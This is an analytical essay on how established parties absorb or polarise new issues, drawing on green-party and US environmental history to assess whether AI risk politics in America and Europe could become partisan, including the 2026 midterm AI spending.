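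Local success may not carry over to a state campaign, where companies have more reason to spend. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent over $200 million on a California ballot measure that exempted them from a new employment law, and won. In 1976 California voters rejected the anti-nuclear movement's measure by two to one, after the power industry had campaigned hard against it. But the measure had worried the state's politicians. Days before the vote, they passed a milder law that banned new reactors until there was an approved way to dispose of the waste, and California has not licensed a new nuclear plant since.

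## How established parties respond to a new issue

Established parties can respond to a new party's issue by adopting a milder version of it, attacking it, or leaving it alone. California's politicians took the first approach with the anti-nuclear measure of 1976, passing a milder law of their own. Political scientists agree that the choice affects how well the new party does, but they disagree about how. In the United States, where new parties hardly ever win seats, an issue that one big party adopts and the other opposes may last for decades as a dispute between them. However, laws on it become harder to pass and easier to reverse.

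### Ignore, oppose or adopt

In the standard theory of party competition, parties and voters have positions on a line, for example from the least environmental protection to the most, and people vote for the nearest party. Under this theory, a large party that is losing votes to the greens can only win them back by moving closer to the greens' position. *Competition Between Unequals* (Meguid, 2005) argued that large parties can also change how important the issue is to voters and which party voters see as its most credible advocate.

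A party that follows a dismissive strategy keeps quiet, and voters take this as a sign that the issue is unimportant. A party that follows an adversarial strategy argues against the new party campaigning on the issue, perhaps by saying that jobs come before clean rivers. The argument brings news coverage to river pollution and shows people who care about it which party is on their side. A party that follows an accommodative strategy promises much the same as the new party. This also draws attention to the issue, but voters who want results can now get them from a party that might form a government.

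| Strategy | Salience of the issue | Ownership of the issue | Expected effect on the new party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | Falls | Unchanged | Loses votes |
| Adversarial | Rises | New party's claim gets stronger | Gains votes |
| Accommodative | Rises | Moves to the established party | Loses votes |

Under this theory, a large party also has a reason to interfere when other parties compete for votes it can't win. Conservatives lose few supporters to the greens, so they may want the greens to do well at the expense of the centre-left. *Why New Political Parties Sizzle or Fizzle* (2008), a University of Rochester announcement of Meguid's later book, gives an American example. In 2000 the Republican Leadership Council paid for television adverts that praised Ralph Nader's environmental record, since most of his votes came from Democrats. The announcement credits this tactic with tipping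 the election to the Republicans, which is hard to believe because the adverts ran in Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin, all of which the Democrat Al Gore won.

Meguid tested the theory on green and far-right parties in 17 Western European countries between 1970 and 2000. When both main parties opposed a niche party's issue, the niche party's vote was about six percentage points higher. Its vote was substantially lower when they ignored or adopted the issue. But Grant and Tilley point out that there was no country where both main parties opposed the greens in the period Meguid's book covers. The six-point difference therefore presumably comes from far-right parties and may not apply to the environment.

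Meguid's evidence on adoption includes the British Greens. After their surprise result in the 1989 European election, Labour and the Conservatives both tried to look as green as possible, and in Meguid's account Labour eventually took over the issue. In *Up and Down with the Greens*, Rüdig, Franklin and Bennie attribute the Greens' collapse to cycles in public attention, the economy and the electoral calendar. They found that the 1989 result was an environmental protest vote that left people's party loyalties unchanged. If they are right, many of those voters would have returned to their usual parties whatever Labour promised.

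### The age of the green party

Grant and Tilley repeated the test with more countries and later elections. They used party manifestos to classify the main centre-left and centre-right party at each election. They counted promises to protect the environment as adopting the green issue, and support for free markets or farmers as opposing it. They classified a party as dismissive if these subjects took up less than 5 per cent of its manifesto, or if the two kinds of statement were about equally common. This measure is crude, since a party can praise farmers for reasons unrelated to the greens.

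At first the results contradicted Meguid. In a model of how the green vote changed from one election to the next, the greens did about 1.2 points better when both main parties adopted the issue than when both opposed it. Grant and Tilley suspected that this was because most of her elections took place in the 1980s and 1990s, when green parties were new. In their Model 5, the effect of adoption by at least one main party therefore depends on n, the number of national elections the green party has contested:

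effect on the green vote = −1.38 + 0.44 × n

| Elections contested | Calculation | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.38 + 0.44 | −0.94 |
| 3 | −1.38 + 1.32 | −0.06 |
| 8 | −1.38 + 3.52 | +2.14 |

When established parties adopt environmental issues, they reduce a green party's vote share by almost one percentage point at its first election, make hardly any difference at its third and increase it by about two points at its eighth. These effects are large for parties as small as the greens.

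Grant argues that a large party's environmental promises hurt a new green party but help an established one because voters know the established one better. Few people could say what a new green party offers that a large party promising cleaner air does not, and the large party is more likely to deliver it. After three or four campaigns, voters know the greens and associate them with the environment. A large party that promises climate action then makes the subject seem more important and more respectable, and some of the people it persuades vote green.

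The loss to young parties is less certain than the upward trend, because the −1.38 is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. It is also hard to separate the effect of a party's age from that of the period, because few green parties had fought eight elections before the 2000s, and by then climate change had become a much bigger subject. When Grant and Tilley split their data by decade, opposition from the main parties helped the greens most in the 1980s and adoption helped them more in the 21st century. Either the period or the parties' age could explain this pattern.

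The formula is not much use for understanding the new AI parties. RegleraAI.nu won less than 0.94 points of the vote in Sweden, so it could not have lost that much. Campaigners who work as pressure groups want a large party to adopt their issue. Adoption could still weaken their organisations, if supporters decide that the party will deal with the issue and stop paying their subscriptions.

### When established parties take up the environment

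*Going green* (Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries, 2013) argues that a party's response to the greens depends on how many votes it could lose to them and whether political and economic conditions make the environment a likely vote winner. Its analysis of manifestos from 19 West European countries between 1980 and 2010 found that other parties emphasised the environment more when green parties were successful.

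Abou-Chadi (2014), in *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts*, found the opposite in 16 countries over almost the same period. For each extra percentage point the greens had won at the previous election, the share of an established party's manifesto that dealt with environmental protection or industrial productivity fell by about 0.46 points. The result held when he counted only statements in favour of the environment.

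The results probably conflict because the studies made different comparisons. In a country where people care a lot about the environment, green parties are likely to be strong and large parties are likely to talk about it, even if neither causes the other. Abou-Chadi removed this problem by comparing each party only with its own past. His study is therefore the better test of cause, although most parties fought fewer than ten elections in the period it covered.

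He also explains why a large party might prefer to say nothing about the environment. In surveys from six European countries, 42 per cent of people who named the environment as one of the two most important problems thought a green party was best able to deal with it. Only 16 per cent of those who named immigration thought the same of a far-right party. A large party that talks about the environment therefore helps a green competitor, as Grant and Tilley's result for older green parties would suggest. Events can override this reluctance. After the Chernobyl accident, established parties increased the share of their manifestos devoted to these subjects by nearly two percentage points.

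No party owns AI risk in this way. In Pew's survey of July 2026, half of Americans agreed with neither party on AI, and no European party is known mainly for the subject. An established party could therefore take up the issue today without helping a rival. But if Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries are right, having no rival to fear also makes it less likely to do so.

### How the environment became a party issue in the United States

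In a country with two large parties, an issue that people in both parties once supported can become associated with just one of them, a process called partisan sorting. The environment is probably the best-documented case. Around 1970 both American parties wanted credit for cleaning up pollution, and Richard Nixon, a Republican president, signed several of the main laws.

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on their votes. *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (Karol, 2018) found that most members had mixed records in 1969 and 1970. Democrats scored higher on average, but many from the South and West voted against the League's positions, and a good number of Republicans, mostly moderates from the Northeast, voted for them.

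In 1980, House Democrats averaged 54 and House Republicans 37 on the League of Conservation Voters' environmental scorecard (Environmental Health News, 2021). By 2016, the averages were 94 and 5 (Society of Environmental Journalists, *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*). In 2017, Republican senators averaged 1 (Eos, *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*). The scores may exaggerate the divide, because the League chooses which votes to count and, according to Cama's *Gap widens between Dems, GOP in new green scorecard* (2024), overwhelmingly supports Democrats. But the choice of votes alone seems unlikely to explain why the House gap grew from 17 points to 89.

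Public opinion divided later. The table below combines several survey questions, so only rows with the same question are strictly comparable. The first two rows and the figures for 1997 and 2021 come from *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, part of a history that Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts wrote with the AI safety movement in mind. The figures for 1998 and 2008 come from Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change?* (2013). Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are from Pew.

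| Period | Question | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-to-late 1970s | Government spends too little on the environment | About 10 |
| End of the 1980s | Same question | Close to 0 |
| 1997 | Gallup question on global warming | 15 |
| 1998 | Global warming has already begun | −1 |
| 2008 | Same question | 35 |
| 2021 | Gallup question on global warming | Over 50 |
| 2026 | Government should do more about global warming | 56 |

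Accounts of the 1980s differ. The Society Pages, summarising an academic study of the same spending question, reports that the gap held steady from 1974 to 1990 rather than closing. In both accounts, it widened after that.

Voters have divided along party lines most over climate change. In March 2026, only 6 per cent of Republicans told Gallup that they worried "a great deal" about it, compared with 38 per cent for polluted drinking water, according to UPI (2026). Republicans have stayed much more concerned about local pollution that people could drink than about a global problem.

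### Why the parties divided

One explanation is that the parties came to represent places with different economies. Members of Congress whose constituents drill for oil have a reason to vote against environmental rules. In 1971 and 1972, energy and mining employed 0.40 per cent of people in Democratic constituencies and 0.27 per cent in Republican ones. By 2015 and 2016, the Democratic figure had fallen to 0.24 per cent and the Republican figure had risen to 0.74 per cent, largely because white Southerners, including those in oil states, had moved to the Republicans.

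Karol tested whether regional economies explain the divide between the parties by looking at states with one senator from each party. The two senators represent the same people and industries, so their scores should have stayed fairly close if regional economies were the main cause. Instead, the scores moved apart about as much as the parties' scores did in the Senate as a whole, so regional economies can explain only a small part of the divide.

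Money and organised groups explain rather more of the parties' division over the environment. The League of Conservation Voters nearly endorsed Jimmy Carter in 1976, endorsed him in 1980 and has backed every Democratic presidential candidate since. The oil and gas industry gave 62 per cent of its donations to Republicans in 1990, and that share later grew to an overwhelming majority. Two senators from the same state could therefore depend on different donors and activists. But donors also reward politicians who already agree with them, and the donation figures begin only in 1990, when the parties in Congress were already moving apart.

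Some of the opposition's money funded efforts to cast doubt on the science. A study summarised by The Society Pages links the growing partisan gap among voters after 1990 to conservative foundations and think tanks that challenged whether environmental problems were real. This explanation fits the timing of the change in public opinion well, but it fits Congress less well, since Karol finds that party had been gaining influence over members' votes since the late 1970s.

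He sees Ronald Reagan as central to that earlier change. Reagan sided with the "Sagebrush Rebellion", a campaign by people in western states against federal control of land, and told a crowd to count him in as a rebel. Many voters are more firmly attached to a party than to any opinion on a policy, so they often adopt its leaders' views. Opinion on abortion followed a similar course. Republican voters were slightly more likely than Democrats to favour abortion rights until the mid-1980s, well after Republican leaders had begun to oppose those rights.

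Guber found evidence of the same process on global warming. She grouped Gallup's respondents by how well they said they understood the subject, and found that Democrats and Republicans diverged only as their reported understanding increased. They were apparently learning their party's position as well as the science, since learning the science alone should have brought them closer together. But the measure is self-reported, and committed partisans may be quick to claim expertise.

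Heninger also blames the environmentalists. He argues that in the 1980s and early 1990s they looked for allies among Democrats and neglected Republicans who were still open to persuasion. Two badly designed proposals, an energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, were then easy for opponents to attack. *A Review of "Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?"* finds critical flaws in his report, and its author would have recommended that an academic conference reject it. Heninger's account also starts rather late, when Reagan had already been president and Congress had been dividing for years. Still, other countries' experience supports his broader point that the split was not inevitable.

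### Countries where the parties divided less

*Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries* (Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan, 2024) used surveys from 36 countries between 1993 and 2020 to measure how much of the variation in people's answers can be explained by their choice of party.

Suppose that 100 voters are split evenly between two parties, and that half of the 100 want strict climate policy. If each party has 25 supporters of strict policy, party accounts for none of the variation in views. If one party has 45 and the other has 5, party accounts for 64 per cent of it. Total support is the same in both cases, so opinion can divide along party lines without any change in the number of people on each side. Caldwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in real countries, where changes in average opinion, or in how widely people disagreed,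 did not explain the growth in party divisions.

Partisan divisions over the danger of climate change grew clearly in 14 countries, including the United States, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and Britain, and stayed low in the other 22. By the end of the period studied, party divided Americans more over climate danger than over the economy. In Japan and Taiwan, party hardly affected people's views on climate danger.

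In much of Western Europe, the growth in divisions over climate concern came mainly from supporters of green and right-wing populist parties. Proportional representation may help explain this, because it gives the people with the strongest views parties of their own, so the large parties do not have to take opposite sides. But it cannot explain the growth in Britain, where green and populist voters accounted for little of it before 2020.

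AI Impacts cites a 2021 Pew survey that found no significant gap between left and right on climate change in seven of 17 rich economies: Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore. Caldwell and colleagues found growing divisions in the first three. The results may differ because Pew compared left and right, whereas Caldwell and colleagues counted any link between party and opinion. South Koreans report strong conflict between the parties in general, so a country can apparently have bitter party politics without dividing along party lines on every issue. Neither study shows why East Asian countries avoided this division on climate.

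### Where the American parties stand on AI

The broadest agreement on AI in Congress so far came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. In May, with only Republican votes, the House had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, led the effort to pass a version in the Senate. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, first negotiated a weaker version with him and then proposed removing the moratorium altogether. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

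The margin overstates how much the senators agreed. Cruz voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and others may have done the same. Blackburn spoke mainly about protecting children and musicians, and Republican governors objected to Washington overriding their states. Her concerns were those of the AI backlash and theirs were about federal power, and a senator could share all of them without worrying about AI risk. The vote also did not settle the matter for the party's leadership. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

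Some bills deal with AI risk more directly. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring the most advanced AI systems to go through a federal programme that would evaluate dangers such as loss of control. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

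The bill had not become law by early December 2026. In November, the magazine Reason argued that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. That month Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This may help him find Republican partners, but both sponsors of the original bill are on the left, so Republicans who might accept parts of it now have to defend agreeing with Bernie Sanders.

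Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) is the closest equivalent for AI to the League's scores. It rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) on five topics. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

This suggests that sorting has started on data centres but not yet on AI safety. But averages can hide divisions within parties. Two parties would both average 3 if every member were neutral, or if each party were half sceptics and half boosters. An even split within each party would resemble the American argument over banning alcohol, which divided both parties internally for decades. AI campaigners would then have allies and determined opponents in both parties.

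Newsweek reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost in November were AI boosters. It does not compare this with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, so the figure can't show that support for AI caused any of the losses.

Democratic and Republican voters differ only modestly on AI risk. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Politico poll that asked people to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Sixty-six per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans said they would stop. The 11-point gap is about as large as the one on environmental spending in the 1970s. The question makes stopping sound very reasonable, so it is more striking that 38 per cent of all respondents said they would carry on.

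The partisan gap on data centres depends on whether people think they are being asked about a local development or an environmental problem. In CBS's exit poll, majorities of both parties opposed having a data centre in their community. When Gallup included the environmental impact of AI data centres in a list of environmental problems, most Democrats worried about it a great deal, while at most 38 per cent of Republicans did. A campaign that calls data centres an environmental threat may therefore draw them into the parties' fifty-year conflict over the environment.

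### Are European parties absorbing the issue?

Large parties in Europe have taken up some AI safety concerns without a niche party threatening to take their votes. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the two members who led its work on the act came from the centre-left and the liberals. In Britain, a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but once in office the party repeatedly delayed the bill. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties had supported ControlAI's call for such rules.

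These moves are accommodative in Meguid's sense, but they involved little commitment. Voters could not easily punish Labour for the delay, because no rival party had made AI risk its own issue. Sweden's government came closer to a dismissive strategy when its minister for digital policy said in the election debate that the country could do little about the danger.

Green parties might seem likely to take up AI risk, since they have adopted other causes before. Grant and Tilley cite work suggesting that the German Greens gained support as they added feminism and multiculturalism to their programme. The British Greens are broadening in a similar way. New Statesman (2026) reports that only one in five of their new voters put climate or the environment among their top three issues, and that their leader, Zack Polanski, talks mostly about living costs, public services and a political system that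 favours elites.

A left-wing party could fit AI into its message, but mainly by talking about rich companies and lost jobs. Such a party would be a good partner for the AI backlash. It would have less reason to focus on the risk of losing control of AI, which few of its voters have asked about, and its support might put off conservatives who also fear a catastrophe. So far, the European left has shown more interest in who profits from AI than in whether anyone can control it.

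### What could push AI towards one party

The environmental record suggests that the behaviour of national leaders matters most. In August 2026, Trump wrote that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres. If Republicans come to see caution about AI as a Democratic position, Guber's research suggests that those who follow politics closely will turn against it first. A Republican presidential candidate in 2028 who worried openly about AI risk could stop this, at least for a while.

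Republicans have already tried to take back the data centre issue. Before the midterms, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. The bill failed, and he lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, who had attacked him over data centre subsidies. Meguid argues that adopting an issue works less well after a party has ignored it for a long time. One senator's defeat in a bad year for his party is weak evidence for that, but other Republicans could draw the same lesson and act sooner.

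Donations could also push the parties apart. The biggest AI-focused election funds supported candidates from both parties in 2026, which gives neither party a financial reason to oppose the industry. Oil companies' donations followed roughly the same pattern before shifting heavily to the Republicans. Campaign groups face a similar choice over endorsements. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger advises the AI safety movement to keep building alliances in both parties, even after one turns hostile, and to avoid taking positions on unrelated subjects. Each added position reduces the number of people who agree with all of them.

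He also recommends local issues, which tend to cut across party lines. The 2026 results only partly support this advice. Local votes on data centres united Democrats and Republicans, but data centres are also the topic that most divides the parties in Congress. A local grievance can apparently become partisan as quickly as any other issue once it is useful in national advertising.

The movement could survive if AI risk became a Democratic issue. American environmentalism has had reliable support from one party for decades, and that party's politicians expect trouble from their own voters if they neglect it. But its policies come and go with each change of president. Insurance Journal describes how quickly the second Trump administration reversed measures to lower emissions, including some that predated Biden. Environmentalists can try again when their party returns to power. People who expect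 an AI catastrophe within a few years might not get a second chance, so they have more to lose from their issue becoming partisan than environmentalists did.

An early sign that the parties are dividing over AI safety would be a growing gap between the AI safety scores of senators from the same state but different parties. Because these senators represent the same constituents, such a gap would mean that party had begun to matter more than local opinion. Among voters, the gap should appear first between Democrats and Republicans who say they know a lot about AI.

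## Which groups join the coalition, and on what demands

Whether AI risk becomes one party's issue will depend partly on who its campaigners ally with. Only a few per cent of American voters chose a candidate mainly because of AI in 2026, so the campaigners need allies, who will want something in return. West German environmentalists had the same problem in the 1970s. They allied with groups they disagreed with on many issues, and some founders of the resulting Green party left before it won a seat in the federal parliament.

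### The protest at Wyhl

In 1973 the government of Baden-Württemberg announced plans for a nuclear power station at Wyhl, among the vineyards of the upper Rhine. Winegrowers feared that steam from the cooling towers would cause fog and keep the sun off their vines. Many were conservatives who voted for the Christian Democrats, the party behind the plan. Across the river in Alsace, French villagers were fighting a planned lead factory at Marckolsheim. In 1974, 21 citizens' groups from both banks formed a joint committee. Protesters occupied the French site that September, and the French government withdrew the factory's permit early the next year.

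Wyhl itself was divided, since the plant promised jobs and tax revenue. In January 1975, 55 per cent of the village's voters backed selling the land to the power company. Work began in February, protesters occupied the site the next day, and police soon cleared them with water cannon. A few days later about 28,000 people came to a rally, and some of them retook the site and held it until the autumn.

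Each group contributed something the others lacked. Television viewers with no sympathy for student radicals saw police dragging away middle-aged farmers. Students from nearby Freiburg could stay for weeks and knew activists across the country. Scientists lectured at a "people's college" that the occupiers ran in the woods and supplied technical arguments for the legal case. In 1977 a court in Freiburg halted construction because the design lacked protection against a burst reactor vessel. A higher court later reversed the ruling, but the state never resumed building.

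Members of the alliance had to agree only on opposing a reactor at Wyhl, so it could include winegrowers who voted Christian Democrat and students who hoped for a revolution. Local people also insisted on nonviolence. At Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany, where radicals from the cities played a larger part, some protesters fought the police in 1976 and 1977, but both plants opened in the 1980s.

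Most of organised labour remained opposed to the environmentalists. In November 1977, about 40,000 trade unionists rallied in a Dortmund stadium in support of coal and nuclear power, which they saw as a source of jobs.

### How the German Greens built a party

A party needs more than one demand, because its members of parliament also have to vote on taxes and pensions. The founders of the West German Greens in 1980 included Herbert Gruhl, a former Christian Democrat MP who had written a bestseller about the plundering of the planet; Petra Kelly, who had left the Social Democrats; and members of small communist groups that were falling apart. That March they agreed on a programme that leaned strongly to the left and included a 35-hour working week. It appealed to the student left, but Gruhl quit within a year, and the Greens lost much of their conservative wing with him. He founded a rival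 ecological party, which has never entered the federal parliament.

The peace movement brought in far more people. In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe if talks with the Soviet Union failed. The Social Democratic chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had pushed for the plan, so many of its opponents looked for another party. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and the Greens entered parliament in 1983. The missiles arrived at the end of that year, and the peace movement then shrank. The Greens' alliance with the peace movement had also committed them to taking West Germany out of NATO, which for years gave other parties a reason to keep them out of the federal government.

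Feminists changed how the Greens worked. In 1984 the party's members of parliament elected women to all six of their leadership posts, and in 1986 the party reserved at least half the places on its candidate lists for women. The Social Democrats adopted a weaker quota two years later. But the Greens' support for abortion rights made Christian environmentalists less comfortable in the party.

By then the Greens were quarrelling over whether to govern. The "Fundis" (fundamentalists), whose best-known figure was Jutta Ditfurth, thought sharing power would make the party like any other, and wanted to use parliament mainly as a platform for the protest movements. The "Realos" (realists) around Joschka Fischer thought a party that refused to govern would never close a reactor.

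The state of Hesse tried the Realos' approach first. Its Social Democratic premier, Holger Börner, had said in 1982 that people on building sites used to settle such matters with a roof batten, but by 1985 he needed Green votes and made Fischer his environment minister. The coalition broke up after 14 months over a plutonium factory in Hanau and lost the next election. The Realos prevailed only after the western Greens lost all their federal seats in 1990. Ditfurth and many other Fundis left the party the next year.

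In 1998 the Greens and the Social Democrats formed a federal government. The Greens got a law supporting renewable electricity and an agreement with the power companies to close the country's reactors. They also had to support NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. At a party conference that spring, a protester threw a bag of red paint at Fischer, by then foreign minister, and damaged his eardrum. Many pacifists left, and anti-nuclear activists complained that some reactors would run for another two decades.

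Nearly every partner the Greens took on made it harder for someone else to stay in the party. The Greens survived these departures partly because nobody who left built a successful rival.

### Why Norway's greens stayed small

Norway had most of the same groups. Between 1979 and 1981, environmentalists and Sami reindeer herders tried to stop a dam on the Alta river in the far north, and the state sent about 600 police officers to remove them. The government built the dam, and the dispute did not produce a strong green party.

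One reason is that these groups already had parties to vote for. In the 1972 referendum on joining the European Community, many environmentalists campaigned with farmers, fishermen and the left for the winning No side. Afterwards the Socialist Left, the Liberals and the farmers' Centre Party competed for green votes. The government also consulted and subsidised environmental organisations, so they had less to gain from starting a party. And Norway never built a nuclear power station, which could have united an opposition. The Norwegian Greens, founded in 1988, won their first seat in parliament in 2013 and did not pass the 4 per cent threshold until 2025.

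American opponents of AI are in a position closer to the Norwegian one. Unions and environmentalists are allied with the Democrats, and religious conservatives with the Republicans. If these groups form a coalition on AI, they will probably cooperate on particular bills while supporting different parties.

### The groups that might join an AI coalition

Gage sorts the organisations and donors in American AI politics into six factions. One of them, the Tech Right, opposes the coalition because it believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation helps China. The AI Safety faction wants binding rules for the leading developers and wants both parties to take up the issue. The AI Populists want to make it politically damaging to accept the industry's money, and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. This plan for the Democrats conflicts with the safety faction's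 bipartisan aim, because the safety faction needs Republican votes and the populists benefit if the Republicans look like the industry's party.

The other three factions have spent nothing on elections. MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies. The AI Ethics faction has influence but no money to spend on elections. The Pragmatists work on the wording of bills.

The voters whom these factions hope to reach mostly belong to older groups with complaints of their own.

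| Group | Main demands | Possible conflict with limits on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk campaigners | A pause or ban on the most powerful AI, or binding tests for it | Some want development to stop, while others accept money from a company that continues it |
| Opponents of data centres | Lower electricity bills, protection of water supplies, a local veto | A company can satisfy them by paying more or moving elsewhere |
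| Unions | Job security and a say over AI at work | Construction workers earn money building data centres |
| Parents | Safer chatbots and limits on AI in schools | Age checks might be enough for them |
| Artists | Consent and payment for the use of their work | Royalties would give them an interest in AI companies' growth |
| Religious and populist conservatives | Protection of work and family from large technology companies | Many distrust federal regulators and international treaties |

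The groups agree most easily on a common enemy. Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, a petition from before the midterms, asks politicians to refuse money from the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future. It accuses the network's backers of wanting mass surveillance, the replacement of workers and legal immunity for harm. People could sign it without an opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

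Another progressive petition, Left Action's *Tell Congress to Act NOW to Establish Guardrails for AI* (2026), comes closer to the campaigners' concerns. It cites warnings from people who develop advanced AI and asks for safety testing, protection for children and action against deepfakes. But it also says that this "doesn't mean halting innovation", whereas Pause AI wants to halt at least some of it.

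On the right, the complaint is about who advises the president. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on David Sacks, the president's technology adviser, whose interests he called "fundamentally misaligned with the base". It is less clear who speaks for these conservatives. The campaign group Humans First says it represents Trump's supporters, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration who denies that anyone in the group has any influence in the White House. Humans First also employs an organiser, Alex McCoy, to build support on the left.

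Some alliances might form around a single demand, as at Wyhl. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who co-sponsored the ban on superintelligence, has been looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance. That could produce a law on government use of AI, but it would not bring the libertarians closer to supporting a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Workers in the AI industry are a more unusual partner, since they know the systems and the companies need them. The anti-nuclear movement had scientists on its side, but few of the people who ran the reactors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance* that AI workers joined with unions in June 2026 to launch a super PAC of that name with $5 million.

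### Leicht's case against building a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks AI safety advocates should not try to build a mass movement. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* appeared in 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned about AI risk, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Leicht argues that people join a movement for a vague idea and a few specific demands, and feel betrayed if the demands change. AI safety policy has to keep changing because the technology keeps changing and experts are still working out which rules would help. A movement founded on pausing AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. The policies that safety groups were pursuing, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, were too modest to excite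 many people.

Supporters would also have no way to tell whether they were winning, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Road safety campaigners could count deaths, and could move on from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing their followers. Some apparent victories in AI policy might even be harmful, for instance if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally.

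Leicht expects grievances other than AI risk to eventually set the movement's direction. Technical arguments about loss of control have never drawn mass protests, so organisers would have to appeal to anger about jobs, inequality and the environment. Those causes have simpler demands and more supporters.

His last worry is that the movement would look artificial. He thinks senators voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors worried about AI risk had organised that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as bought. Politicians care less about the votes of 5,000 protesters than about what the protest suggests about how everyone else will vote, and it is weaker evidence of that when the organisers are paid. Expert organisations could also get the blame for the protesters' excesses.

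Leicht prefers organisations that each speak for one group on its own issue. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. His approach resembles the alliance at Wyhl, where farmers took part as farmers, more than it resembles the German Greens.

### The case for a broader base

Organisers reply that AI safety advocates have already tried doing without the public. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a fairly mild safety bill that its supporters had hoped the industry could accept. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the most detailed answer to Leicht, describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men. McCoy, the Humans First organiser, argues in the article that Congress will pass some law on AI whatever happens, and that the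 organised groups that turn up will decide what is in it. He thinks the industry will always have more money and political influence than the safety advocates, so the advocates need constituencies with their own power.

John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, is mainly concerned about extinction but accepts that other issues will get more attention. He says campaigners must take "side roads" through children's safety and data centres to reach people.

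Transformer also argues that campaigners who fear other issues will crowd out existential risk have little to lose by joining a coalition, because existential risk already came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. This argument is good as long as the coalition adds their demand to a bill that would otherwise omit it. It is weaker if Congress passes a popular law on chatbots and children and its members then feel they have dealt with AI.

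### What the money achieved in the midterms

The election funds of 2026 tried three strategies. Leading the Future supported candidates who favoured light regulation. Public First, a network financed largely by Anthropic, supported candidates in both parties who wanted stronger safeguards. Two populist committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attacked politicians they considered too close to the industry. The results below are from Gage.

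| Strategy | Committees | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help candidates who favour light rules | Leading the Future | Lost the three competitive races it chose, won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district |
| Help safety-minded candidates in both parties | Public First | Democrats won, including four in House races; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Punish the industry's allies | Tomorrow Together, Guardrails Alliance | All 11 targets lost (10 people, because both committees attacked Senator Jon Husted) |

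Punishing candidates appeared to be the most successful tactic, but its results are hard to separate from the Republican Party's worst year for a long time. Nine of the ten people whom the populists attacked were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and took the Senate. They also won a majority of governorships for the first time in 20 years, according to *Final Thoughts on Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* (vanden Heuvel, 2026). *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) found that groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, so most of their attack money was on the winning side whether or not it changed any votes.

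A perfect record means little in such a year, as a rough calculation shows. Vanden Heuvel reports that Democrats won at least five of the six Senate seats that forecasters had rated as toss-ups. If each of the nine Republican targets had the same five-in-six chance of losing without any AI money, and the races were independent, the probability that all nine would lose is (5/6)⁹, or about 19 per cent. In fact, a national swing moves races together, which makes nine losses more likely. Some targets probably started in a stronger position than a toss-up, which makes nine losses less likely, so the true figure is uncertain.

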